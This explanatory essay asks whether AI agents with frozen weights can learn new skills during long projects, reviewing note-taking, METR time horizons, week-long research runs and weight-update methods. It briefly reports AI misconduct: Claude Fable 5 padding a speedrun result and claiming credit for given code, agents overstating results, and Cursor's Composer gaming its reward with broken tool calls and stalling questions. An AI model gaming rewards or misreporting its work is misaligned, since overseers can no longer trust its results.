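None of these experiments shows that notes can supply the kind of new skill the plasma project may require. The agents had to discover column names, opponents' habits and growth rates, but they already knew what a column, a bluff and a growth rate were. Because the tests involved no new concepts, they leave open whether notes can convey them. The survival series at least required agents to combine evidence from five differently designed studies into one model of the disease, and no system managed it. But those agents received no scores along the way, whereas the plasma agent can test its ideas by running simulations.

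### The case for relying on notes

*Prosaic Continual Learning* attributes the failures mainly to models not yet being good at writing and using notes. To write a useful note, a model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy of itself would not, and how that copy will interpret the text. Developers could train this ability directly by giving a model a task, having it write notes, giving a fresh copy a second task along with the notes, and rewarding success on both. The training would happen before any particular project, and the weights could then stay frozen.

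The essay also estimates that if half of a million-token window is reserved for the current task, the other half can hold 50 days of permanent notes at 10,000 tokens a day, more than twice the length of the plasma project. More detailed documents can stay on disk. When a better model comes out, it can take over the notes and improve them, whereas changes to the old model's weights would not carry over so simply. One commenter objected that people who depend on notes never master their subject. The author replied that a person reads perhaps ten words a second and a model around 100,000, so for a model, reading a notebook may be more like remembering.

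Some evidence suggests that stronger models manage their notes better. GPT-4o, the oldest model that Guan and colleagues tested, accumulated more skill files than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often, apparently because it wrote a narrow file for each task instead of combining related lessons. But progress has been uneven. In the *Continual Learning Exam*, with the same harness and tasks, Gemini 3.6 Flash passed 23.5 percent of levels, version 3.7 passed 33.7 percent and version 3.8 passed 30.7 percent. In tests by Asawa and colleagues, the larger Claude Opus 4.7 gained less from its full history than Sonnet 4.6 did. None of these experiments included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5, so they may understate how much notes can help now.

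A commenter on the essay argued that better notes would not fully substitute for learning. In the commenter's view, a model can learn the rules of chess from its context, but cannot learn to play like the best human players from a similar amount of material. The commenter thought the same would be true of a new theory developed during a project, because fluency includes skills that nobody can usefully write down. The author replied that Claude can already play a newly invented game after reading the rules and some examples, though it makes mistakes. If it recorded each mistake and the reason for it, a fresh copy with those notes would play better, and the cycle could continue.

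That reply depends on the model correctly identifying why it lost. The plasma agent could fail at the same step by blaming its step size instead of the theorem. But the commenter's standard is higher than most projects need. The plasma agent only has to understand the method well enough to notice when an assumption fails, not as well as the mathematicians who invented it, and it can turn some of that understanding into scripts that check the assumptions. Notes may be enough if the papers contain a dozen such assumptions that the agent can state and test. They will help much less if the redesign depends on a feel for which of many approaches is worth trying.

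## What models with frozen weights have achieved on long and original work

The best public models can finish some software tasks that take a skilled person about 27 hours, more than three working days. This figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Public models run with frozen weights, so anything they learned during those tasks came through their context. But a very long task may not require a model to learn much, and models have done less well on research with no checkable answer.

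### How METR measures long tasks

The 27 hours are a time horizon, a measure that researchers at METR introduced in 2025. They timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, had models attempt the same tasks, and estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. The estimate comes from fitting a curve of roughly this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 27 hours and β is 1, the model finishes 90 percent of three-hour tasks, 75 percent of nine-hour tasks and 25 percent of 81-hour tasks.

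These hours are how long a human would take, so an agent's horizon is the same whether it finishes a 27-hour task in two hours or a whole day. The plasma agent ran for three weeks and could therefore have done work that would take a human several months.

Kinniment and colleagues report that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If this continues, it will grow from 27 hours to H hours in 3.6 × log₂(H/27) months. It would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in 5.6 months, and 160 hours in 9.2 months, which is late August 2027.

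The doubling time seems solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data in several ways and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons are much less certain. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size in the 27-hour figure would move the dates by more than four months in either direction.

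| True horizon in November 2026 | Months to 80 hours | Months to 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 10.0 | 13.6 |
| 27 hours | 5.6 | 9.2 |
| 62 hours | 1.3 | 4.9 |

Checking these predictions will be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost over a million dollars. Tasks of 160 hours would take five times as long.

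### Why the trend may not extend to new skills

Making a task take people ten times as long doesn't always make it harder for models by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that it does. Between two minutes and half an hour, longer tasks were hardly any harder for models, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. Leading models had passed this easy range by March 2025, when the horizon was about an hour, so it doesn't explain their recent progress. But there could be an unusually hard range somewhere above 27 hours, for instance where tasks begin to require knowledge that no model has.

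Whom METR times matters even more for the plasma project. METR times people who already have the relevant expertise and doesn't count the years they spent acquiring it. Suppose two jobs each take an expert 40 hours. One is ordinary numerical programming, and the other is redesigning the plasma program, where the expert is one of the mathematicians who wrote the four papers. By METR's measure the jobs are equally long, although a plasma physicist might need 300 hours of study before starting the second. A model with a horizon of 160 hours would probably finish the first job and might fail at the second. The time horizon mainly measures how long a task a model can complete with skills it already has.

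Results also depend on the kind of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, so developers can use reinforcement learning. METR's update also included tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

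### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's agents do on its researchers' real work. It estimates that in October the agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The curve above, with a horizon of 27 hours and β equal to 1, would predict about 90 percent for three-hour tasks.

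The two results come from different models and tasks, so the gap between them is only a rough guide, but Naam (2026) also found a large gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared horizons, meaning the length of task that models finish 80 percent of the time, extrapolated from benchmarks with those implied by companies' internal data. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's data implied and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a general index of capability instead of using METR's own measurements. The 80 percent threshold is also a problem for real work, because some tasks may be impossible as given. If a quarter of tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would never reach 80 percent.

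The success rate at OpenAI also varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Both kinds of work are familiar to a leading model. The agents may have lacked information, since inference code at a large company probably depends on unusual hardware and private conventions, or the work may be harder, and the percentages don't show which explanation is right.

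In September, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system could still fail at half of all shorter tasks, because the person directing it can redefine the problem when it gets stuck, whereas the plasma agent has to do that itself.

### Two research projects of six days each

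Records of long runs often omit the information needed to tell why an agent succeeded or failed. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reviewed published trials of agents on long real-world tasks and found that almost all lacked something essential, such as public logs or an account of when people intervened. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides a much fuller record of two runs that lasted nearly a week.

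Each agent was given the main question of an AI paper that its authors had written but not yet published, so the agent could not look up the answer. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far they can be controlled. The other was about detecting when the data in a table have changed in ways that make a model's predictions unreliable. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, rented processors, web access and $3,000 to spend on the model. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a leading conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, the agent's paper on personas got a 2 and the one on data changes got a 1, both clear rejections.

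The agents dealt well with practical obstacles. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. Across the agents' hundreds of experiments, a person had to repair only one technical fault, a bug in the harness. Overcoming such obstacles requires both new information, such as what is wrong with a particular machine, and skills the model learned in training.

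They did much worse when their research ideas failed. The agent working on the data question came up with six approaches and had rejected them all by the fourteenth hour, each after a quick experiment. It had more than 100 hours left but never tried a different approach. It wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called that conclusion a huge leap from a few failed attempts. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, when the first of its three methods gave some positive results. It later had to abandon the main finding it had hoped to publish.

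Both agents sent their drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and it accepted none of them in fifteen rounds. It correctly told the data agent that six failed statistics did not prove that nothing would work. The agents responded to these warnings by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. As in Lepori and colleagues' experiment with words on a hidden grid, the model had the information in its context but did not use it where it was needed.

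Forgetting explains only part of this. Because of the bug, the harness reset one agent's session 14 times and the other's five times, and each reset lost some context. Yet their papers failed in much the same ways. The agents did show poor endurance in other ways. Both acknowledged the rules on how long to explore but later ignored them, and their papers exceeded the page limit.

A second attempt at the data question, using GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, also ended in a negative result. This agent found a real dataset that had changed over time, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificial changes. But it spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing the best one properly.

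There were only a few runs, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The graders also had their own approach to each question, which may have made them less open to others. The agents had to submit a paper, so one reporting a negative result may have been the best they could do by the end. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, but the AI reviewer, which had no such history, also rejected every draft.

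The model already knew machine learning well, and the graders thought its first ideas resembled their own early ones. The runs therefore tested whether an agent can recover when its first ideas fail, not whether it can learn a new field. The researchers disagree about whether the model lacked creativity, lacked judgement or had become locked into a belief. The plasma agent faces a similar decision when the standard method fails in its third week, and it could respond with a thorough report explaining why nobody can simulate this device.

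Kirgis and colleagues also cite an experiment that comes closer to testing whether a model can learn a skill from its notes. Researchers at Epoch AI had models play a complex board game 30 times and gave them a scratchpad for recording lessons. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve. The models had presumably read about many similar games, so the obstacle was turning experience into better play, as the commenter on *Prosaic Continual Learning* had predicted for chess.

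### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI has also tested whether a model can invent a method that it has never read about. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They gave agents thousands of dollars' worth of computing time to find an improvement of their own, and compared it with the human one:

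share of the gain = (agent's result − baseline) / (human method's result − baseline)

GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15 percent and Claude Fable 5 reached 2 percent. Claude Fable 5's figure may understate its ability, because Anthropic deliberately limited what it could do in frontier AI research, as Kirgis and colleagues note. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method from their training, did better but did not fully solve the task.

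The plasma agent's job is easier in one respect, since four papers set out the method it needs. The newer models' result is therefore the more relevant one. The right idea was already in their weights, where Byrnes thinks an idea has to be for a model to use it fluently, but they still couldn't get the full improvement from it. The test covered only one method, so it is hard to tell whether they understood it poorly or made mistakes in carrying it out.

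The agents' write-ups also overstated their results, and on a long project later sessions would rely on such claims.

Claude Fable 5 did much better on a narrower task. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, researchers at Fulcrum asked models to shorten the training time of a small network that recognises the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny images. The record was 1.978 seconds. In its best run, Fable cut this by 7.6 percent, to 1.828 seconds, mainly by training first on shrunken pictures and moving to full size later. It had no internet access.

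People who train networks quickly on ImageNet, a collection of larger pictures, have used this idea for years, but it was absent from the public record attempts on CIFAR-10. Fable carried it over to CIFAR-10 in four of its five runs. Claude Opus 4.8 had the same idea in one run but dropped it on the mistaken assumption that an existing solution already used it.

Fable's account of its work was unreliable here too. Its original submission did some of the work before the clock started, which would have cut the time further, to 1.766 seconds. In another run, it claimed credit for several features of the program it had been given. The researchers removed such tricks, reran the program 200 times, and measured a gain of 7.6 percent. This gain is good evidence that a frozen model can combine ideas in a useful new way in a field it already knows.

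### What the proofs of autumn 2026 needed

Mathematics offers stronger evidence of original work. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems. About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7 over a sign error, and by October 9 Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* was reporting cracks in the company's "wall of proofs".

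According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made progress on about one in eleven. That is remarkable for problems that mathematicians had left open, but it also means that the successes are the problems that best suited the model. A company with 4,000 problems can publish the ones its model solves, whereas the agent on the plasma project has to get past one particular obstacle.

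A single prompt also gives the model little to learn from. It may reason for a long time before it answers, but it gets no test results or corrections from outside. It solved each problem with what it had learned in training or worked out in that one attempt. These manuscripts are therefore evidence about what a model can do with the skills it has, and about its endurance within a single attempt, but they don't test whether it can build up a new skill over weeks.

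Anthropic's result of December 2 concerns one famous question, the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator is a rule that transforms vectors, as a matrix does. The problem asks whether every operator of a certain kind has some smaller space of vectors that it always transforms into vectors in the same space. The answer is yes for ordinary complex matrices, because each has an eigenvector and keeps vectors on the line through it on that line. This argument fails for infinitely long lists of numbers, where an operator may have no eigenvector. For example, the operator that moves every number one place to the right and puts a zero in front has none, but it still turns any list that starts with zero into another list that starts with zero, so those lists form such a space.

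Mathematicians wanted to know whether such a space always exists when the lists belong to a Hilbert space, where vectors have lengths and angles much as they do in ordinary geometry. An internal Claude model showed that it doesn't by finding an operator that has none. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the formal version of the proof and ran it through three independent proof checkers, and it passed all three. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces, not just the broader family of Banach spaces, for which mathematicians already had counterexamples.

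The proof looks much more like a new combination of known ideas than a new branch of mathematics. The audit describes the operator as a stack of small shifting blocks, and shifts like the one above are among the first examples students of the subject learn. Antipov (2026) also reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the paper is only five pages long. Five pages can contain a brilliant idea, but they have little room for a long series of definitions that each depend on the last, which is what Byrnes thinks a frozen model cannot learn. He had already accepted that models can solve open problems without producing useful new concepts.

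A proof that nobody understands would be harder to classify. In November, *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that AI had solved a century-old problem and asked whether anyone would ever understand the result. Experts might struggle to follow such a proof because it contains concepts they have never met, or because it consists of thousands of routine steps with no visible plan. A proof checker would accept either kind, so passing the check wouldn't show which kind it was. The first kind would be strong evidence against Byrnes, since the model would have had to build on concepts it invented as it went.

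In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, raised the same concern about understanding in general when they signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. This doesn't settle whether the proofs contain new concepts, but it suggests checking whether mathematicians, or other models, use anything from the proofs in later work.

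### Whether the weights stayed frozen

A finished proof does not show whether the model's weights changed during the work. OpenAI and Anthropic both used unreleased models, and a developer who controls the weights can train a model on variations of a problem during the search. This is less likely for most of OpenAI's manuscripts, because they came from single prompts, but Anthropic's counterexample would look the same with or without such training. The runs by Kirgis and colleagues are clearer evidence of what a model can do with frozen weights, because they used a released model and their set-up did not train it.

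An agent can also train another model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes an agent that carried out post-training from a fairly vague prompt. Post-training is the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. If the plasma agent could do this, it might train a small specialized model on the four papers and query it when needed, without changing its own weights.

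## Updating the weights while the work goes on

If the laboratory controls the weights of the model behind the plasma agent, it could train the model every night on that day's work instead of keeping the weights frozen for three weeks. The agent would then start the next morning with the lesson in its weights and wouldn't have to look up a note. Since late 2025, researchers have published many methods for this kind of training. Some need an expert's solutions, while others need only a score or only a document.

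### From an experience to an update

On day nine, the simulated density turned negative because the device's wall had a sharp corner. To train on this failure, the laboratory first has to choose the data. It could use the log of the failed run, the page of the second paper with the theorem about smooth walls, or a batch of new attempts at the same problem. A wrong diagnosis in the training data does as much damage as one in a notebook, because if the data attribute the failure to the step size, the model will learn to do the same.

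The laboratory also needs a signal for how to change the weights. Supervised fine-tuning, or imitation, makes each token of a worked solution more probable, but somebody has to supply the solution. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Self-distillation gives one copy of the model an answer or an error message, then trains a copy without that information to match the first copy's predictions.

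Training can change every weight, but many methods change only an adapter. The most common kind, called LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + αBA

Here α is a scaling number, A has r rows and B has r columns. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries. With r = 8, A and B together have 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. The temporary change dW that Dherin and colleagues derived has the same form with r = 1, but it differs from token to token and disappears when the text leaves the context.

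Finally, the laboratory has to check what the update damaged. It can give the model the same questions on other subjects before and after training, and restore the old weights if the score falls too far.

### Training on the text itself

Any text provides a training signal, because the model can try to predict each token before reading it. In Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, the model keeps training this way as it reads. The loss for token t is ℓₜ = −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0, and 0.2 gives 1.6. After each token, the basic version changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss:

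Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

The gradient ∇ℓₜ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step.

In a small demonstration, these updates barely helped a model whose earlier training had not prepared it for them. Tandon and colleagues therefore trained the starting weights W₀ to suit the updates. They let the model update itself as it read each training document, just as it would at test time, and adjusted W₀ to reduce the loss during that reading. Their full system updates about once every thousand tokens and changes only the feedforward networks in the last quarter of the layers. Each of those layers also has a second feedforward network that stays fixed, to protect what the model has already learned. Ordinary attention covers the most recent 8,000 tokens.

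A self-training model with 3 billion weights predicted the text of 128,000-token books slightly better than a standard transformer of the same size that could attend to the whole text, and it ran 2.7 times as fast. But it retrieved a pass-key hidden in a text of that length only 6 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for the standard transformer. The updates compress the text and keep mostly what helps predict more of it, and a random number like the pass-key doesn't help. A plasma agent that learned this way might absorb the style of argument in its four papers but lose the constant in the second formula, so it would still need the papers on disk.

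*Select-TTT* (2026) traces fast weights, which a network changes as it runs, to the early 1990s, and notes that researchers can now add such updates to existing models. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) gives a reason to use them even when everything fits in the context window, since a model may still fail to use the evidence there in its answer. Lepori and colleagues found this kind of failure with their hidden grids.

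The amount of computation depends on how many weights change. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) calculates that one step of training all the weights on a text takes as much computation as generating 1.2 times the text's length. It calls this impractical for answering a question about a long document and updates only the matrices that produce queries, so the stored keys and values stay valid. Training all the weights is less of an obstacle in a three-week project. If the four papers come to 100,000 tokens, a hundred training steps on them would take as much computation as generating 12 million tokens.

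### Learning from scored attempts

Reinforcement learning needs no worked solution, only a way to score attempts. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, has the model attempt the same task G times and compares each reward r with the average for the group. The difference is called the advantage:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_G)/G

An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward across the attempts. Training makes an attempt's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. If two attempts out of eight pass a test, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average is 0.25, so the two successes have an advantage of 0.75 and the six failures have an advantage of −0.25. Every token in an attempt shares that attempt's advantage, so when a 300-line program fails because of one bad line, training makes all 300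 lines less probable.

If all the attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Suppose the plasma agent has one chance in a thousand of redesigning its program correctly. The probability that a group of 64 attempts all fail is 0.999⁶⁴, or about 94 percent. The algorithm is therefore least useful on the obstacles the agent most needs to overcome.

A graded score helps because it can rank failed attempts. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) used graded scores to train the open model gpt-oss-120b on one problem at a time. Each run made 25,600 attempts, 512 in each of 50 training steps, and cost about $500. One run produced a program for Nvidia's H100 chip that took 1,161 microseconds, 15 percent less than the best human entry in a competition. Another lowered the best known bound on a problem posed by the mathematician Paul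 Erdős from 0.380924 to 0.380876.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues wanted one excellent solution and did not care about the average, so they changed the advantage. Leaving out a term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, their version is

Aᵢ = e^(βrᵢ) / mean(e^(βr)) − 1

where a larger β favours the best attempts more strongly. Take four attempts with rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 2. The GRPO advantages are −0.75, −0.75, 0.25 and 1.25. With β = 2, the new formula gives −0.94, −0.94, −0.54 and 2.41, so training now discourages the merely decent attempt as well. Later attempts can also start from earlier solutions instead of from nothing.

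The plasma laboratory could score a redesign by how well the simulation conserves energy. If each simulation took an hour, 25,600 of them would take nearly three years one at a time, or 50 hours with 512 running at once. A greater difficulty is that the project needs both a working method and an agent that can revise it when the device changes, and this training does not aim to produce such an agent. Yuksekgonul and colleagues treat the trained model as a means to a single solution, so it does not have to be good at anything else.

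### Learning from a better-informed copy

A score gives the model very little information about a failed run, whereas an error message may identify the line that caused the failure. Self-distillation uses this fuller information by giving it to a copy of the model, which acts as the teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) sorts the methods by whether the teacher sees a correct answer, a demonstration or feedback such as an error message.

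Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, give the teacher a demonstration c along with the task x. The student sees only x and writes an answer y. Training then reduces the average of

ln [p(y | x) / p(y | x, c)]

over the student's own answers. The numerator is the student's probability for the answer and the denominator is the teacher's, so the average is zero when the two copies agree. Because the training text comes from the student, the student gets corrections in the situations its own habits lead to.

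On a task that required choosing the right software tool, the small model Qwen2.5-7B solved 42 percent of cases alone and all of them when shown a demonstration, so the model with a demonstration could serve as a teacher for the model without one. Shenfeld and colleagues then trained the model on tool use, chemistry and medical questions in turn, and it kept each skill while learning the next. They also taught it about natural disasters that happened after its original training. It answered 89 percent of questions with every detail correct, compared with 80 percent after ordinary imitation of question-and-answer pairs and 9 percent after next-token training on the articles themselves. The method took about 2.5 times as much computation and four times as long as ordinary imitation.

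Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, show the teacher feedback on the student's failed attempt. This is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, the method that Epoch AI later challenged agents to match. In one example, the model had to return the numbers up to n and included n itself. The feedback said to leave n out. The teacher then reread the student's answer with that feedback in its context and assigned new probabilities to its tokens. Each token has its own advantage:

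A = ln (teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the advantage is −2.1. Where the two probabilities are equal, the advantage is zero, so training need not penalize the good lines of a failed program. Unlike GRPO, this method also lets the model learn before its first success. On competitive programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8 percent accuracy with it and 41.2 percent with an improved form of GRPO. The method matched the final GRPO score after a quarter as many attempts.

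The teacher's weights gradually follow the student's, and its only advantage over the student is the extra text in its context. The method therefore depends on how much the teacher can learn from that text. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a model with 3 billion weights learned too little from demonstrations to teach well, and did worse than with ordinary imitation. The method beat imitation by four percentage points at 7 billion weights and by seven at 14 billion. If Byrnes is right that a model can't understand a truly new field by reading about it, the teacher won't understand the plasma papers either, and training will pass its errors on to the student.

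Self-distillation might still get around his limit on depth by working in stages. Suppose the model can form six levels of new concepts in one pass and the field has eight. The laboratory could train the first few levels into the weights, then have the updated model read the later chapters. Concepts that once took many layers to work out might then be available in the early layers. Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this, because its three skills did not build on one another.

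### Turning a document into an adapter

Self-distillation takes many training steps for each new document. A hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs weights for another network, can learn to do the whole job at once. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained one on a large collection of documents with questions about them. For a document c, the hypernetwork H produces an adapter H(c). Training adjusts H so that the model with this adapter, but without the document, gives the same answers as the original model with the document in its context:

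minimise KL( p(y | x, c; θ) ‖ p(y | x; θ + H(c)) )

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Once trained, the hypernetwork turned a new document into an adapter in under a second. On SQuAD, a reading test with short passages, a small model with these adapters reached 82.5 percent of the score it got with the passages in its context.

*Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) scaled this up to DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model with 284 billion weights. Given the preceding text of an unfamiliar document, the model predicted the next token correctly 84.9 percent of the time with its adapter and 63.4 percent without it. This measures how well the model can reproduce a document, which is a weaker achievement than using what the document says. Each document also had at most 4,096 tokens, and the four plasma papers together would fill about 25 documents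 of that length.

These hypernetworks take as input the frozen model's internal vectors as it reads the document. If the frozen model doesn't reach the eighth level of concepts in one pass, its vectors won't contain that level, and the hypernetwork has only a limited number of layers in which to compute it. The method therefore looks better suited to manuals and records than to a deep new theory. *vSFT* (2026) uses generated adapters more interactively. A supervisor comments on the agent's work in words, and the hypernetwork repeatedly turns these comments into new weights during the work. People can keep and edit the comments as ordinary text.

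### Why new training overwrites old abilities

All these methods risk catastrophic forgetting, because the same weights serve many tasks and training on one task measures only the error on that task. For example, suppose a network with two weights outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for the inputs (x₁, x₂). With both weights at 1, it has learned an old task, which is to output 2 for the inputs (1, 1). The new task is to output 3 for the inputs (1, 0).

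The second input of the new task is zero, so w₂ has no effect on the error, and gradient descent changes only w₁. It ends with the weights (3, 1), which solve the new task but give 4 on the old one. The weights (3, −1) would solve both, but training on the new example alone never finds them because it never changes w₂. Mixing old examples into the training would adjust w₂ too, but a large model has far too many abilities to include examples of them all.

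Training by imitation can make a model worse even at the subject being taught. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, on medical questions with answers that left out the reasoning. The model learned to write shorter responses, and its accuracy on such questions fell from 31.2 to 23.5 percent. Using self-distillation on the same data instead raised accuracy to 43.7 percent, since the teacher still reasoned at length. In another test, the teacher's KL divergence from the original model was about half that of a model trained by imitation. A smaller change generally does less harm to other abilities.

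Some forgetting still remains. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that ordinary self-distillation treats the teacher's predictions as the complete solution, which favours new learning as strongly as possible. A gentler method would move the student only part of the way toward those predictions. Chan, in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, suggests that in-context learning could also reduce forgetting. If the model can tell from the context which task it is doing, training can target that task more precisely.

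### Reciting a fact and using it

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested how well updates survive further updates. They invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C, and trained them into Qwen3 models one at a time. After training each fact, they asked new questions about it, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Under lenient grading, a model got credit for stating only that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C, but strict grading required it to conclude that the vessel would melt.

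Training on a single repeated statement of each fact left lenient scores 26 to 28 percentage points above strict ones, so the model could often recite a fact it couldn't use. Training eight times as long on the same statement did not help. With 24 varied examples for each fact, such as paraphrases, questions and consequences, the gap shrank to 3 or 4 points. Varied prompts that only asked the model to recall or restate the fact, with no worked conclusions, still cut the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points. A likely reason is that repetition teaches the model to complete one sentence, while varied questions teach it to produce the fact from many starting points.

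The researchers then trained the model on twenty facts in sequence, about one for each day of the plasma project. At the end, the model correctly answered 1 percent of questions about the first nineteen facts if training had used repetition, and 46 percent if it had used varied examples. Another experiment separated the training of an earlier fact from the training of the ten facts that followed it.

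| Training for the earlier fact | Accuracy on it after ten facts taught by repetition | Accuracy on it after ten facts taught by varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Whether the earlier fact survived depended on how much damage the later training did. How well the model had learned the fact made no clear difference. The size of the updates may be part of the explanation, because repetition changed the weights more.

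The models had not entirely lost the forgotten facts. When a model taught by repetition failed every question about a fact, its log probability for the original statement typically retained 69 percent of the increase from training. About two-thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a later fact. The later training seems to have left much of the earlier fact in place, but often led the model to answer questions about it with material from later facts.

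The updates also weakened other abilities. Even with varied examples, the average score on a mixed set of mathematics, general knowledge and formatting questions fell from 81.0 to 62.3 percent over the twenty updates. An agent that learned twenty facts but lost that much general ability would be worse off.

In O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, self-distillation retained 27 to 31 percent of the earlier facts when the student wrote the answers, compared with 46 percent for imitation. This seems to conflict with Shenfeld and colleagues' results, but they used a larger model and a sequence of only three skills. O'Neill and colleagues' imitation data also contained answers written by Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger model.

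The first version of *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), released in July, tracked facts through up to 100 later updates. None of the remedies tested kept earlier facts reachable, and the paper concluded that putting facts in context was the reliable method when they must survive later updates or combine with other knowledge. The revised version omits the longer runs and that conclusion. The main experiments used a model with only 4 billion weights and no extended reasoning, and most of the facts contradicted what the model had already learned. New mathematics may contradict much less of that. The results are still a warning for nightly training, since a single fact is much simpler than a new skill.

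*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, which tests continual learning on real changes in news, open-source software and users' personal histories. Its questions cover six abilities: acquiring a fact, replacing an outdated one, resolving indirect references, combining new facts with old knowledge, noticing when an unmentioned fact matters, and recognising what the system doesn't know. For example, if a software library renames a function, an agent should use the new name in a program even when the request doesn't mention the change. Methods that retrain the model and methods that retrieve text both showed systematic failures.

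### Retraining in commercial use

Cursor already retrains Composer, the widely used AI agent built into its code editor, and can produce a new version of the model's weights every five hours. Daily Dose of Data Science dates Cursor's announcement of this to March 2026. The company collects billions of tokens from real sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards and trains the model on them. It prefers real sessions because a person is much harder to simulate than a computer.

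The measured gains were small. According to a summary by daily.dev, the agent's edits remained in Composer users' code 2.28 percent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. The model also learned to game the reward by making broken tool calls, which avoided a negative score, and by asking unnecessary questions to put off risky edits.

At that pace, Cursor could release about 100 versions during the plasma project. But each version learns from a huge number of sessions, so it picks up habits that please programmers in general and would pick up little of a single laboratory's new mathematics.

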